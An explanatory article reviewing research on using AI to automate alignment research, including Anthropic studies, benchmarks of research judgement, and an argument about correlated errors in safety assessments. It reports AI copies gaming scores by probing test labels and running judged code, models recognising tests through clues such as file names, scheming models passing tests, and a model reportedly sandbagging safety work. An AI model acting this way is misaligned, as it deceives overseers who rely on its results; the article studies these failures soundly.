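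The researchers then tried two of the methods on new kinds of data. Anthropic reports that the best one reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. When the team applied a top-performing method to Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been noise. The researchers had tried only a simple version, so the small gain may not reflect a fundamental limit.

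The copies of Claude also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they changed the predicted label for a single test example and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the right answer. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when the researchers tried to block them, Claude found others. The researchers disqualified the cheating entries they detected, and they recommend testing AI-discovered methods on entirely new data.

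Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that understanding and verifying Claude's methods took them far less time than proposing those methods would have. This is the researchers' impression rather than a timed comparison, but it directly supports the claim that checking takes less time than producing. The ideas were ones that people could still follow, and a score had already separated the good ones from the bad. The researchers expect ideas to become harder to verify if training rewards only the outcome.

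### Ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a second Anthropic project, used Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and privacy violations. For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed method was given about 30 minutes of training on one processor and scored on three to five benchmarks.

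The score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed. If a method closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 33%, but the geometric mean would be zero. A method therefore gained nothing by improving only the easiest benchmark.

For comparison, 28 people who had published on at least one of the failures spent up to eight hours each developing methods, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving Claude a human idea to start from didn't improve its results.

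Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and Claude's figure is inflated by being the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high.

Further tests show that luck wasn't the whole explanation. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that Claude had never seen. The selected methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced misbehaviour in almost all the audits by Petri, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke another. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of those 39 produced a reported method. Most of the cheating was rerunning the same method in the hope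 of a luckier score.

A measurable target lets people choose the standard while AI does most of the generating and testing. Using AI for this work is also cheap, since Claude cost about $4 an hour and the human researchers $150. But the target covers only what somebody decided to measure, and its precision is limited by the measurement.

The study's check for side effects illustrates this. It rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, but it tested instruction following with only 200 prompts, so it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, yet the instruction-following score fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times. The cases aren't fully independent, because they involve only five models,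 but the methods probably did some damage. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged.

They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging", although researchers can measure many common failures. A model that does well on all ten might have another failure that nobody has a benchmark for, possibly the one fatal property that Wentworth worries about.

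### Research judgement without a score

AI also seems to make much better research decisions when it has a score to guide it. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed successive experiments on eight AI research problems, while a separate AI wrote the code. To reach the same score, the best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing for its experiments as the best human expert did.

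Another benchmark, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tests judgments about which of two proposals for safety research is better, a question that no experiment had settled. Experienced researchers rated AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs on which they felt strongly. Other human researchers would agree with these verdicts an estimated 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time and guessing would give 50%.

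Even after the discussions and the selection of clear cases, people disagreed on almost a quarter of the pairs. Lack of time may be part of the reason. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the model also had little opportunity to think.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models reason about philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. The index mostly reflects how closely a model's ratings of arguments match those of human experts. The best model scored 73.6 out of 100 in August, against an estimated ceiling of about 91, and scores have risen steadily since late 2024. But a model that recognised a flaw the experts had all missed would lose points on benchmarks like these, so they can show that AI is catching up with expert judgement but not whether that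 judgement is right.

### From sound papers to a wrong conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that experts' shared mistakes could make automated alignment research dangerous even if the AI doing it isn't trying to deceive anyone. They imagine a series of AI systems, each of which helps people study the next. The research must produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next system is to be scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, people deploy the system and it joins the research.

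Bowkis and colleagues start from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which Leike also uses. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, so experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them, for instance about what a paper implies. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, where training on human approval would teach the AI to repeat people's systematic errors.

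Alignment research includes such tasks because people can't measure what they most want to know. They can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and see what it does, so they have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then decide how much these reveal about the real system. Even work that looks well defined involves such decisions. Someone who automates the search for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results.

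Developers then have to combine many results whose uncertainties may be related. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a system isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. Each paper may be sound given its stated uncertainty, but if the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

A smaller example shows how much this can matter. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. They give it one opportunity to lie about a mistake and another to switch off its monitoring, and it passes both tests. A model that isn't scheming always passes. Both tests assume that the model can't tell a test from real use, and there is a 20% chance that this is wrong. If the assumption holds, a scheming model passes each test 10% of the time, independently. If it doesn't, the model recognises both tests and passes them. A scheming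 model's chance of passing any one test is therefore

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 28%.

Developers who treat the tests as independent will calculate its chance of passing both as 0.28², or about 8%. The correct figure is

0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 ≈ 21%.

The mistake grows with the number of tests:

| Tests passed | Chance of scheming, if developers treat the tests as independent | Correct chance of scheming |
|---|---|---|
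| 1 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| 10 | less than one in a million | 4.8% |

Nobody has misreported a result, and each test on its own supports the conclusion the developers draw from it. The error comes only from combining them. After two tests, eight more of the same kind barely reduce the risk. One equally strong test that relied on a different assumption, perhaps one that examined the model's internal activity, would reduce the risk from 4.9% to 1.4%.

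In the example, the developers could find the shared assumption by reading the two test designs. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some connections will be unknown, and that papers can be related as a group even when no two of them are. The connections can also change suddenly, as when a new model gains an ability that many earlier papers assumed it would lack.

### Why AI errors may be harder to find

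Human researchers make these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from AI. One, discussed earlier, is that training for approval leaves the errors people tend not to notice. AI also makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, it might name a test file "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested can learn from the name what the test is for. Models can also pick up much subtler clues, through channels that no human reviewer would check.

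Copies of one model share many blind spots because they had the same training, so a hundred papers written by them may be less varied than a hundred by different people. Reviewers will have more papers to read and less time for each. Eventually, some arguments may rely on concepts that people can't follow at all.

In most sciences, later experiments expose errors that reviewers missed. Alignment researchers can't rely on this for the final assessment, because people may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI must do the hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time.

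They see two ways to train it to do this, and both have unsolved problems. One is to train on related tasks that people can check and hope that the ability carries over. For example, a model might learn to design good honesty tests by predicting the results of existing ones, but the training won't help if those tests don't measure honesty. The other is scalable oversight, which splits a question into parts that people can judge more easily. Some parts will still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree, and existing methods such as debate offer no good way to recombine answers whose errors are related.

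### Replies, and what would count as evidence

Carlsmith, writing a year earlier, had already accepted that evaluation might fail on conceptual work. He disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mostly about how much experiments can improve evaluation. He expects strong commercial incentives to help, since companies also want AI to design products and do biology, where results are also hard to judge. But he concedes that any resulting solutions could come too late, or only with systems powerful enough to be dangerous.

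Another reply is that people who know AI research contains hidden errors will give it less weight. They would then waste much of its potential but wouldn't become falsely confident. Giving it less weight would help with isolated errors, but much less with a shared one. Suppose the developers in the example distrust their tests and assume that a scheming model passes each one 50% of the time instead of 28%. If they still treat ten passes as independent, they will put the risk at 0.02%, when it is really 4.8%.

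Some people expect AI to learn fuzzy tasks through more training on a growing range of checkable ones, and cite its progress in writing as evidence. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing reliably, so models could have learned it from human feedback instead. Progress on a task where human feedback is known to mislead would be better evidence.

Both sides propose similar experiments. Researchers can use questions that specialists find easy to judge but other people don't, or finished research whose outcome isn't in the model's training data. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them with AI help. Carlsmith's optimism would gain support if non-specialists with AI help caught most of the errors that specialists know about, including shared assumptions, and if models that did well on easier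 tasks reliably did well on harder ones. The results would favour Bowkis and colleagues if reviewers grew more confident while the errors remained, or if they caught faults in single papers but still overrated the whole collection.

The Anthropic studies provide evidence for both sides. Tests on new data and on a production model exposed the limits of Claude's methods before anyone relied on them, as Carlsmith would hope. But the researchers hadn't foreseen the tricks they caught, and they can't know how many others they missed. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

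All these experiments would be less informative about a model trying to mislead its overseers, because it could behave well whenever people were able to check. It could also withhold good ideas, which reviewers can't discover by reading the mediocre ones it hands in. Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that a model would do this, but it may not be unlikely. According to frmsaul, OpenAI recently said it had caught its model GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks.
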